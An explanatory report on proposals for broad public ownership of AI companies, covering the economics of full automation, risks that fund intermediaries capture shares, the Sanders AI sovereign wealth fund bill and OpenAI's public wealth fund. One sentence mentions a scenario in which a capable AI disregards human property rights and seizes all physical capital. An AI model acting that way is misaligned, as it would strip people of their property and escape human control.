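# Keeping broad ownership of advanced AI from being captured by the intermediaries that hold it

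## How people can own a share of AI, and why someone else usually holds it

Broad ownership of artificial intelligence means that citizens, workers or the public have a stake in the companies that build AI systems and in the machines that run them. Politicians, economists and some of the companies have proposed it as a way to spread the income from AI if paid work becomes scarce. People can hold the stake themselves, or someone else can hold it for them. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Elon Musk said he intends to give every child in America one share in SpaceX, his AI and space company, while the AI developer Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund". A child who holds a share is an owner, while someone whose shares are held by another party is a beneficiary. The party that holds or votes the shares for them is an intermediary, such as a fund, trustee, holding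 company or state agency. Most of the detailed proposals use an intermediary, which brings the old risk that the holder may use the shares for its own benefit.

### Why ownership matters if machines do the work

Most people live on wages, and for a long time this has worked tolerably well. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, says that the share of national income going to owners of capital in developed countries has ranged between 20 and 40 percent. It attributes this to capital's need for labor. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands to use it, so as the rich accumulate capital, each piece earns less and each worker earns more. If robots and computers could do the work without people, more machines would bring in more income without raising anyone's wage, and the owners' share would climb toward 100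 percent.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model much the same idea in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They write output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human thinking work and AI is software. Physical capital needs instructions, which come from people or software. As long as some essential tasks still need a person, people remain the bottleneck and wages keep a stable share of income, however good software gets at everything else. Once software can do every essential task, physical capital becomes the scarce input. In the limit, all income goes to physical capital and none to human work or AI software.

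If income ends up with the owners of data centers and robots, as the last part of that result suggests, a stake in a company that owns little besides its models may pay well for some years and then pay less. Trammell, however, expects the largest gains at young firms built around AI. Both views could be right if those firms also come to own the hardware, but a fund that invests only in AI developers is betting that they will.

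Labor's share of US nonfarm business income has already fallen, from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to the chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the fall happened before 2010, and *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. The decline therefore does not show that automation has arrived. The argument for wide ownership rests on a forecast about full automation, which nobody has yet observed.

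The forecast is alarming because so few people own much. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. For publicly traded shares it seems to be well over 0.9, and about 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022. About half of poorer households' wealth is housing, and a cheap house doesn't help build or run robots. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, Trammell thinks the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

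### Ordering the proposals by control

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research organization Epoch AI, rank the remedies by how much control people get over the capital itself, as well as over the money it earns. They take AGI (artificial general intelligence) to include full robotics. Philanthropy ranks lowest, because people depend on the goodwill of whoever owns the robots. Universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone cash, comes next. Under it, citizens influence the companies only by voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms that do business in their territory.

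Trammell and Ho rank a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns, one step higher. Such funds typically employ professional investors and, according to Fortune (2026), operate under laws that set how money comes in and when it can be withdrawn. The fund lets the state act as a shareholder as well as a legislator and collect dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Ho place universal basic capital above that. It gives each person income-earning assets, such as shares, so that people vote the shares and receive the dividends themselves. Their ranking ends with devices that would let owners switch off the machines.

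They concede that control has more than one dimension. A democratic fund that votes a large block aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of scattered shareholders would have, and a scheme could hand out shares without votes. They give this point too little weight, because the ordering ranks legal title, which is a poor guide to who decides. Universal basic capital can also still involve a middleman. In one version that Growiec and colleagues describe, large firms would have to transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would then issue equal "supershares" to everybody.

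In theory, a tax can spread income as evenly as a gift of shares. In the full-automation limit of the model above, taxing capital income at a rate t and paying the money back in equal amounts multiplies the variance of incomes by (1 − t)², so a 50% tax leaves a quarter of it. Taking half of everyone's capital and dividing it equally would have the same effect. Over time the two policies differ, because under the tax a narrow group still owns everything. Growiec and colleagues expect that group to hide assets, move them abroad, and lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than profits. Basic capital grows with the capital stock, so it doesn't need to be indexed to profits.

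Moving assets abroad would also get easier. Trammell imagines an investor who holds equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At a 100% return, which is conceivable if robots build robots, this takes a year at most. A public shareholder still receives its dividends after such a move, whereas a tax office may get nothing. But the public shareholder must first acquire the shares, and owners who see that coming can leave beforehand. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, wants ordinary people to have a "universal basic share" of profits and admits that capital flight could devastate a country that tried this alone.

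### Would transfers last, and would property?

The worry behind the ordering is political. Trammell and Ho set out an argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers. Factories brought workers together in cities and employers wanted them literate, and both made it easier to organize and strike. If people's labor becomes comparatively worthless, they can't gain leverage by withholding it. Their basic income then depends on the state continuing to pay it and on firms continuing to obey the state, and neither has much material reason to do so.

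Trammell and Ho also think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, above all the elderly, and these transfers need not stop. Rich taxpayers support a legal system that punishes any of them who cheats, and each pays because the others would enforce the rule. Such an arrangement can last, but the same reasoning implies that voluntary gifts from robot owners could last forever, and as far as Trammell and Ho know, nobody proposes to rely on those.

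The elderly are a weaker precedent than they look, because their political power doesn't come only from their votes. They also have working children, and most workers expect to be old one day and want the system to be there. Under full automation nobody would work, so only the vote would remain, and it may not be worth anything without some other kind of power behind it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell suggests that this need not be power over production, since the ability to cause destruction may stay widely spread even when the ability to produce does not. He hopes, without offering much of a plan, that societies can find a less destructive equivalent that still lets people demand a say in the laws.

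Shares have a similar weakness, because a share is a legal claim that somebody has to enforce. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people remain the main holders of capital and that the world keeps respecting private property indefinitely and at any scale. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery doubts that AI could dominate everything while property law stays stable. Growiec and colleagues include a scenario in which a sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights and takes all physical capital, but they set it aside because no redistribution policy would matter in it.

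If property law collapses altogether, basic income will collapse too, so this objection gives no reason to prefer cash to shares. It does weaken the claim that ownership is secure in itself. Ownership adds a second obstacle, because a government that wants to stop paying must take away property as well as repeal a benefit, and courts in most democracies make taking property harder. The obstacle is much smaller when the state itself holds the shares.

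### Why someone else holds the shares

Giving everyone shares directly, without a holder, is difficult partly because small savers mostly cannot buy into private firms. The fraction of American corporate capital in these firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell. Large investors can buy into them, and can spread the fixed cost of investigating a company over billions of dollars. Trammell and Ho suggest that wealth management for small owners might be a natural monopoly, meaning that one big manager would do it more cheaply than many. A fund could also solve the problem of getting millions of shareholders to vote together.

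Another risk is that people sell their shares. Someone who needs rent money this month has good reason to sell a share that would have paid out for decades, and buyers will be waiting. Growiec and colleagues say that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate basic capital, because otherwise its effect on inequality would collapse. But if owners may not sell their shares, someone has to hold the shares for them, or at least keep a register of who owns what.

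Trammell adds that concentrated ownership is efficient where investment has economies of scale. Without frictions, people would willingly hand their capital to a few managers in exchange for a promised portion of the returns. On this view, ownership tends to move to intermediaries unless someone prevents it, and small owners are left with only the promise.

### Income rights and control rights

An ordinary share carries an income right, which is the right to dividends and to the proceeds when the share is sold, and a control right, which is the right to vote the share, appoint directors or veto decisions. The two can be separated by design, as with non-voting shares, or by a holder's promise never to vote. A stake with income rights but no usable control rights is a passive stake.

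Stacking companies can also separate control from income rights. Suppose a family owns 51% of company A, A owns 51% of company B, and B owns 51% of company C, which does the actual business. Scattered small investors own the other 49% at each level. The family picks A's board, A's board votes the majority in B, and B's board votes the majority in C, so the family runs C. If C pays $100 in dividends and A and B pass on everything they receive, B gets $51, A gets about $26, and the family gets about $13.27. The family has full control of C but only about 13% of its income rights. Each level multiplies the family's share of the income by 0.51, so a fourth would bring it down to under 7%.

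This gap lets the family profit from damaging the company. If C overpays by $100 million for supplies from another firm that the family owns outright, the family loses about $13 million in dividends and gains $100 million through the supplier. The small investors at the three levels bear the remaining $87 million of the loss. Economists call this tunnelling, which means moving value out of a company to those who control it through deals that the other owners do not share in. The family would gain nothing from the overpayment if it owned all of C, because it would be paying itself.

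The same gap can be even wider in a citizens' fund. Its managers, or the ministers who appoint them, may vote all of the fund's shares while having the same tiny right to its income as any other citizen.

### Why small owners do not watch the holder

Beneficiaries are the obvious people to monitor the intermediary, but each has little financial reason to do so. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a federal fund of AI shares worth $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), which links to his press release. Divided among some 340 million people, that comes to about $20,600 each, a large sum for many households. But a decision that raises or lowers the fund's value by 1%, or $70 billion, changes each person's share by only about $206. With a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, a person's expected gain from voting well is about a fiftieth of a cent,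 far too little to justify spending an evening reading the fund's accounts.

If someone does read them, almost all of the benefit goes to 340 million other people. That reader may be up against a bank, a founder or a party official who stands to receive 1% of the $70 billion, or $700 million, and can afford lawyers. The imbalance is the same whether the beneficiaries vote the shares themselves, elect the fund's board, or elect a politician who oversees the fund among many other duties.

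People vote in national elections even though the same calculation would keep them at home, so money is not their only motive. Duty and anger also matter, and a newspaper scandal can move people to act when financial accounts do not. This helps with large, visible abuses, but less with a management fee that is slightly too high for thirty years. It also makes sense for beneficiaries to pay a professional to watch on everyone's behalf, but that professional is another intermediary.

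Control also costs less when other owners are passive. The family in the example needed 51% at each level only because the other investors might all have voted against it. If most of them never vote, the family can keep control with a much smaller stake.

### Four forms of capture

Capture means that the intermediary, or whoever controls it, uses the shares for purposes other than the beneficiaries'. It can take four forms, according to this report's own classification.

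- The holder uses the votes. It puts allies on company boards, protects managers it likes, or makes companies serve a political campaign. Dividends may go on arriving in full, which makes this easy to miss.
- The holder takes the income. High fees and tunnelling both do this, and so does a fund that keeps the dividends and spends them on itself.
- The holder spends or sells the assets. A government short of money can run the fund down to cover a deficit, or the managers can sell its shares cheaply to friends. Next year's income goes as well as this year's.
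- The holder changes the rules. It rewrites the charter or the statute so that it may do what it previously could not, for instance by lifting a cap on withdrawals, creating a new class of shares with extra votes, or narrowing the list of people who qualify.

A fund can produce poor results without having been captured. An honest fund can buy the wrong companies, and a fund with 340 million beneficiaries will displease many of them however it votes. When beneficiaries disagree, for instance about whether an AI company should slow down for safety if that means lower dividends, it can be hard to tell whether a fund has been captured or has only sided with some beneficiaries over others.

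A defense against one form of capture can also leave another open or make it worse. If a fund gives up its votes, no minister can use them to install a friend as chief executive, but the founders' votes then count for more and the fund can no longer stop them from tunnelling. A strict limit on withdrawals protects the assets only while the limit is hard to repeal.

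## The Sanders bill: half of the large AI companies in a federal fund

The federal fund of AI shares that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 began as an idea in tax law. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) argued that companies with generative AI should pay a one-time tax in their own shares instead of in cash. A young company can lose money for years and owe no income tax, but it can issue shares at any time. The professors wanted to repay the public for the books, pictures and conversations used to train the models, give displaced workers an income from the technology that replaced them, and give the public a say inside the companies.

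Sanders's bill takes half of each company, which is more than the professors had in mind, and gives all the fund's votes to a seven-person commission.

### A tax paid in shares

Many companies have several classes of shares with different voting rights, so the law has to specify which classes a company owes. In the simplest version that Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe, the company issues new shares in exact proportion to the classes it already has. Private investors then hold the same classes as the public and have the same interest in profits reaching shareholders. Bearer-Friend and Polcz worry that the public would have different control rights at different companies. This seems a minor problem, since a fund with a tenth of every class has a tenth of the ordinary votes at every company. A bigger drawback is that the public would get a piece of the whole company, including parts unrelated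 to AI.

Alternatively, the company could move its AI business into a separate entity and hand over part of that entity. The public would then own only AI, on the same terms at every company. But this design would make tunnelling easier, because the entity would have no outside investors to notice if the parent moved value out of it. In a variant without the separate entity, the law would define a new kind of share, with whatever votes, board seats and claims on profit legislators choose. They could also give the public a passive stake by leaving out the votes, as an earlier proposal for paying wealth taxes in kind did.

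Bearer-Friend and Polcz also consider who should hold the shares. If every citizen received some directly, the compensation would reach the people who were owed it, and they would notice it, as they noticed stimulus checks. But most small shareholders never vote, and those who did would each have little influence. A publicly managed fund with an appointed or elected board could vote its shares as a block. It could pay out cash or issue shares in itself to citizens, and it would borrow against its holdings instead of trading them. Since the professors want influence over the companies as well as money, their argument favors the fund. They accept that it might earn less than a private investor would, as public pension funds often do, because return is only one of its purposes. Accepting lower returns is reasonable, but it makes capture harder to detect, because poor returns no longer count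 as evidence that something is wrong.

They name no tax rate, but they say they "do not envision a controlling interest", which is why the tax applies only once. A company that handed over 5% every year would be mostly publicly owned by the fourteenth year.

### Who pays, and what they must split off

The Senate's text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year. "Infrastructure" includes chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers. The definition of advanced robotics sets no minimum capability, and a semi-automated industrial machine that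 uses some AI could qualify.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would reach Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the aim is to spread the income from AI, this breadth is one of the bill's better features, since much of that income may go to the owners of the hardware. The article also treats the $200 million threshold as counting money from all sources, but the bill's text counts only receipts from the listed activities.

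Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them. After that, the AI company could do nothing but AI. It could not lend to or invest in other businesses, enter joint ventures with non-AI companies, or share directors or officers with them. No entity engaged in another business could hold it, so a parent company couldn't keep the AI business as a subsidiary and overcharge it for office space or computing. The fund would therefore have a stake only in AI, which is the main advantage of the separate entity, and private shareholders would remain alongside the fund to watch for tunnelling. The bill doesn't stop a founder from personally owning both the AI company and one of its suppliers, though the fund's directors would at least be present when the board discussed the contract.

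Read literally, the rule against outside holders might also exclude investment firms that do other business, which the drafters probably didn't intend. Ninety days is also very little time to break up a company like Google, whose AI is part of nearly everything it sells.

### How many shares make 50%

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes "a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies", which could mean two different things. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 new ones to the fund, the fund owns 50 out of 150, or one third of the company. For the fund to own half, the company must issue 100 new shares. In general, a company with N shares must issue N × s/(1 − s) new ones to give the fund a fraction s of the company.

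Under the Senate text, the Treasury must hold 50% of all outstanding shares, in every class, immediately after payment, and all of its shares must be newly issued. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* reads the text the same way and gives an example in which 100 shares become 200. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%, and because the company gets no money for the new shares, that holding would be worth about half as much. This fall in existing owners' percentage when a company issues shares to others is called dilution.

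If Sanders's $7 trillion is half of what the companies are worth, a third of their value would be about $4.7 trillion, and the 5% annual payout he promises would be about $690 per American instead of $1,030.

Dilution could also shrink the fund's stake if a company issued more shares to other people. The bill prevents this by making the company give the fund one new share for every share it later issues to anyone else, including employees. This rule dilutes the private owners more, which matters because companies that build data centers raise a lot of capital. Say the company with 200 shares wants to sell new investors a tenth of itself. Without the rule, it would issue about 22 shares, and the fund and the old private owners would each drop from 50% to 45%. With the rule, it must issue 25 shares to the investors and 25 to the fund. The fund stays at 50% and the old owners drop to 40%, so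 they give up twice as much of the company as they would without the rule.

Buybacks, by contrast, would increase the fund's stake. If the company bought back 20 shares from private owners and canceled them, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 180, or almost 56%. The bill has no provision that would reduce the stake again.

With half of the votes, the fund could in principle block decisions but not force them through. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, described this as "equal representation on each company's board". In practice the fund would often have a majority of the votes cast, because many private shareholders don't vote. If a fifth of the private votes go uncast, the fund has 50 of the remaining 90. The tax would also reduce a founder's share of the votes from 60% to 30%. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares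 entitle it to, and at a company with scattered owners this could mean most or all of the board. The bill therefore goes well beyond the limited stake in *Sharing the Algorithm*, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, welcomed it as their own idea put into practice.

### Seven commissioners and five goals

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and vote all of its shares. The President would appoint the seven commissioners for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, choosing from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The Senate Majority Leader would list candidates for chair and for the members for labor, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would list candidates for vice-chair and for the members with experience in fund management and in privacy.

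The two leaders who submit the lists both come from the majority party in their chamber, so Sanders's summary is generous in calling these "bipartisan names provided by Congress". The minority's only role in drawing up the lists is that the senior minority member of a committee must be consulted about five of the seven seats, excluding the chair and vice-chair. At most four commissioners may belong to the same party, but the other three could be friendly independents. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name, and it doesn't stagger the first terms. One President with allies in charge of both chambers could therefore fill the entire commission at once.

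The rules on private conflicts of interest are much stricter. Commissioners and their spouses may not own any interest in a covered company. Commissioners may not have worked for one in the two years before they join, or work for one in the five years after they leave. The commission must publish all its votes at least quarterly, in a machine-readable format. These rules would make it hard for an AI company to bribe a commissioner with shares or the promise of a job, but they would do little to stop a commissioner from taking orders from a politician.

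The commission has to promote "worker welfare, public safety, fair competition", environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors on company boards have to advance the same goals, and may do so even against the financial interests of the company or its other owners. Shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Reason argues that this defeats the purpose of the fund, because a company that acts against its financial interests is unlikely to stay profitable. That objection is overstated, since solvency is one of the five goals and a company can give up some profit without becoming insolvent.

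The bigger problem is that the goals have no order of priority. A commissioner can cite worker welfare to justify making a company keep an unneeded office open in a friendly senator's state, or solvency to justify closing it. Almost any vote serves one of the five goals, so a court or a journalist would have difficulty showing that the commission had used its votes for improper ends. The goals also don't include a good return for citizens, the people the fund is supposed to serve.

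### Who can dismiss the commissioners

Under the bill, the President may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". American law has used this formula for independent commissions for about a century. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that the same kind of protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer law.

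According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the President and be removable at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which independent commissions had relied. The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks Congress can probably no longer protect members of any independent commission that wields executive power from removal at will.

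This Court seems unlikely to see the AI commission as an ordinary investor, because the commission would sit inside an executive department, with a mandate from Congress to change how private companies behave. A defender of the bill could reply that voting shares isn't executive power. The Court's examples of executive power were issuing binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court, and the commission would do none of these. The Treasury would collect the shares, and the FTC would enforce the separation of businesses.

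Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the commission as modeled on the Federal Reserve to shield it from political pressure. On the day of the Slaughter ruling, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors in Trump v. Cook, but it relied on that institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new commission would lack. The commission as written also only weakly resembles the Federal Reserve, since the governors serve staggered 14-year terms.

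If the protection fails, a President could call commissioners before an important vote and tell them how to vote. Firing a few would be enough to show the rest that they could lose their jobs for refusing. The President would still need the Senate's consent for replacements, but might prefer to leave the seats empty, and the bill sets no quorum for decisions.

Congress could fix some of this by adding a quorum or requiring more than a simple majority, neither of which is in the present bill. The Congressional Research Service mentions both as options that the ruling appears to leave open. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree on how to vote the shares, the four from one party would always need someone from outside it. That would slow decisions, and a President who can fire all seven could still put pressure on them, but it would be better than the present text.

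### The payout, and the power to change it

The $1,000 check is less certain than the publicity suggests. The Senate text only authorizes Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average value for the year, less running costs. Congress would have to pass another law to spend the money. It could then divide the money between direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment as it liked, or appropriate nothing. No citizen would have an account, a share or a right to any particular sum. Yet Sanders's summary says that the fund "will distribute 5 percent of its market value", and Reason also reports that everyone will receive payments each year.

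The Treasury Secretary also has some influence, because many AI companies are not listed on a stock exchange and the Secretary decides what their shares are worth. A higher valuation raises the ceiling on what Congress can spend.

The fund also needs cash for its payouts. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies typically pay no dividends. He argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) that the government would therefore have to sell shares until no revenue was left, force the companies to pay dividends, or collect new shares every year. The bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of shares, which rules out compulsory sales but does not provide another source of cash.

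On the $7 trillion estimate, a full payout would be $350 billion a year. Private owners, who hold the other half, would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year. For comparison, IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) reports an estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Dividends that large would compete directly with investment.

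Bearer-Friend and Polcz now suggest that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence, because its stake is so large. That would work for a while, but if the fund sold 5% of its holding each year to make the payout, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The matching rule wouldn't rebuild the stake, since it applies only to newly issued shares. A 30% stake still carries a lot of influence, but the fund would be temporary, because it would be selling its control to make the payouts. Borrowing against the shares, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest, would postpone the sales and add interest.

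Citizens don't elect the commissioners, instruct them how to vote or approve changes to the payout. Their only influence is through national elections. *Sharing the Algorithm* mentioned electing a board and giving the public shares in the fund, but the bill does neither.

Congress could also change any part of this arrangement by passing another statute. It could raise the 5% limit in a recession, sell the shares to cover a deficit, replace the five goals or abolish the commission. It could repeal the clause that forbids using the fund to rescue failing AI companies, and would be most tempted to do so in a severe crash.

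The Social Security Act of 1935 offers a precedent, according to a commentary from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford. The original act planned for a large reserve of payroll taxes, and some of the act's supporters feared what would happen if politicians invested it in private companies. Congress limited the reserve to government bonds and within four years had largely abandoned the plan for it. Canada did better with its national pension fund, which the Hoover Institution holds up as a model. Changing the law that governs it requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces, so a single parliamentary majority can't do it. The Sanders bill has no equivalent. American states could perhaps play the provinces' role, but only if they owned part of the shares, because otherwise a later Congress could undo the arrangement.

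### One shareholder on every board

The commission would place directors at every large AI company, all of which compete with one another. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, fears this would lead to widespread coordination. It cites section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. It also claims, wrongly, that common ownership of competitors is generally illegal. Anyone may own shares in two rivals, and index funds routinely do.

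Common ownership changes incentives, even if nobody conspires. Suppose one AI company can cut its prices, raise its own profit by $60 million and reduce a rival's by $100 million. Its private shareholders would want the price cut. The fund owns half of both companies, so it would gain $30 million on one and lose $50 million on the other, which gives its directors a financial reason to object. A citizens' fund differs somewhat from a private owner because its beneficiaries also buy AI services and gain from lower prices, but its accounts would include the $20 million net loss and leave out the customers' savings.

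The bill bars the commission from using its rights in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every director has the same goals. The bill names no penalty and no enforcer for the clause. It is also unclear whether the clause covers what the fund's directors do in board meetings or only how the commission votes its shares.

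A deeper difficulty is that the fund exists partly to allow some coordination. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the press release from his Senate office, Sanders says that Americans must have the ability to slow AI down. If the commission gets five developers to hold back new models until outside testers have examined them, it has coordinated their competitive conduct. If the clause forbids this, the commission can only restrain one company at a time, and that company will lose customers to the other four. If the clause allows it, the clause may forbid little besides price fixing.

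The bill would be clearer if it specified which kinds of joint action are acceptable. It could allow common safety requirements, provided that the commission published them beforehand, and ban any discussion of prices, wages or customers. It would also have to bar each company's directors from sharing what they learn with directors at rival companies. As the bill stands, the public would see the commission's votes every quarter but not the conversations between its directors.

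### How the professors answer other objections

Some of the companies would certainly sue. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair value when it takes private property, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the tax takes nobody's existing shares and only makes them less valuable, as many taxes do. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

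They admit that a demand for cash counts as a tax more easily than a demand for a specific asset, and that no court has tested whether listed shares are close enough to cash. Shares in an unlisted company are less like cash. The dilution argument also applies to extreme cases. If a company issued 99 new shares to the government for each existing one, shareholders would still keep all their old shares, but a judge would probably call that a taking. A half stake is much closer to that extreme than the modest stake for which the professors first made the argument.

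They concede that the tax would delay AI. Investors would put in less money because they would own less of the result, and public directors might pause some projects. They consider both effects less harmful than what AI is already doing. But the tax has no stated rate, and the higher the rate, the harder that judgment is to defend. People who think AI is moving too fast may welcome the delay, but they can't also count on the full $7 trillion.

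Their answer on corruption has changed more. In the 2025 article, they argued that buying into a few favored companies was far more corrupting than "broad, but low-level, holdings" across a whole industry. The bill's holdings would be broad but large, and they now compare it with a voluntary deal instead. President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have discussed such a deal, and Polcz and Bearer-Friend report in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that OpenAI is considering a 5% stake for the government. The professors expect voluntary deals to be negotiated in private, to give the government non-voting shares in exchange for weaker regulation, and to be open to unwinding by this or a later administration.

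They are right that a statute with published votes is more open than a private bargain, but that doesn't necessarily make it less exposed to capture. A President who controlled the commission would have half the votes at every major AI company in the country, whereas a government with a non-voting 5% stake would have little power to misuse. Avi-Yonah prefers a "golden share", which carries special control rights whatever its size. This would avoid the dispute over dilution, but it would give citizens little or no income and leave the same politicians in control. He adds that voters may blame the government for harm done by companies it partly owns, which is part of a wider conflict between owning companies and regulating them.

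### Where the bill stands

The bill, S. 4825, has made no visible progress since June 18, when Sanders introduced it and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, listed one sponsor and no further action as of mid-August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had already called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

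Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in December 2026. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* still mentioned the ownership bill only as something he had introduced. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce a different bill in 2027, one that would suspend advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, which relays an Axios report. The HotNews.ro article mentions no plan to reintroduce the fund.

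## OpenAI's public wealth fund and personal share accounts

In April 2026, two months before Sanders introduced his bill, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth AI brings. The proposal is a single paragraph, which Gardels quotes in full in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could buy shares in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to supply its first shares or money.

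OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) does not say who would hold the fund's shares, who would vote them, who would appoint the managers or whether the managers could sell the shares. The answers would determine how easily someone could capture the fund. OpenAI may have left these questions open on purpose, since its introduction to the paper describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The plan would also give the companies a say in what they hand over, so the shares may well come without votes, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect of voluntary deals.

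The best part of the paragraph is the broad portfolio, because a fund that also owned ordinary firms using AI wouldn't have to bet on AI developers alone.

### The talks over a donated stake

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Fortune (2026) reports that he had been pitching the idea privately to officials well before Sanders announced his plan. In June 2026, President Trump said that the public could "essentially become a partner".

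In July, the Financial Times reported a proposal for OpenAI to donate 5% of itself to a public fund and for other American developers to give similar stakes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The report named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but none of them had publicly agreed. Altman's model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays state residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware reports that he had approached people including the president and the secretaries of commerce and the treasury. The talks were still "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

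As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a deal. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, a late November article about a possible government stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, mentions the OpenAI stake only as something Altman discussed in July. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, from around the start of December, does not name a stake in OpenAI. Approval from Congress has also become harder to get, because Democrats won control of it in the midterm elections and some of them want to investigate the stakes the administration already has.

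The shares' voting rights are as unsettled as the rest of the plan. The Next Web points out that OpenAI would have to decide on them, and perhaps renegotiate the powers of the nonprofit foundation that owns 26% of the company and legally controls it. If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, the foundation's stake would fall to 24.7%, a drop too small to threaten its control. With 5% of the votes, the government would be a minor shareholder, and its main power over OpenAI would still come from regulation.

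### About six dollars a year

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, as the Sanders bill would allow, each person would get about $6 a year.

Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relays a CNBC report that OpenAI has since held a new funding round at a higher valuation of $1.25 trillion. The stake would then be worth $62.5 billion, or $184 per person, and would pay each person $9 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year from 5% of OpenAI alone, the company would have to be worth about $136 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

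Each person would get more if every large AI company took part. Sanders values a 50% stake in the companies his bill covers at $7 trillion, so a 5% stake would be worth $700 billion. That comes to about $2,060 per person, which would pay about $103 a year. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on companies that haven't agreed to give anything.

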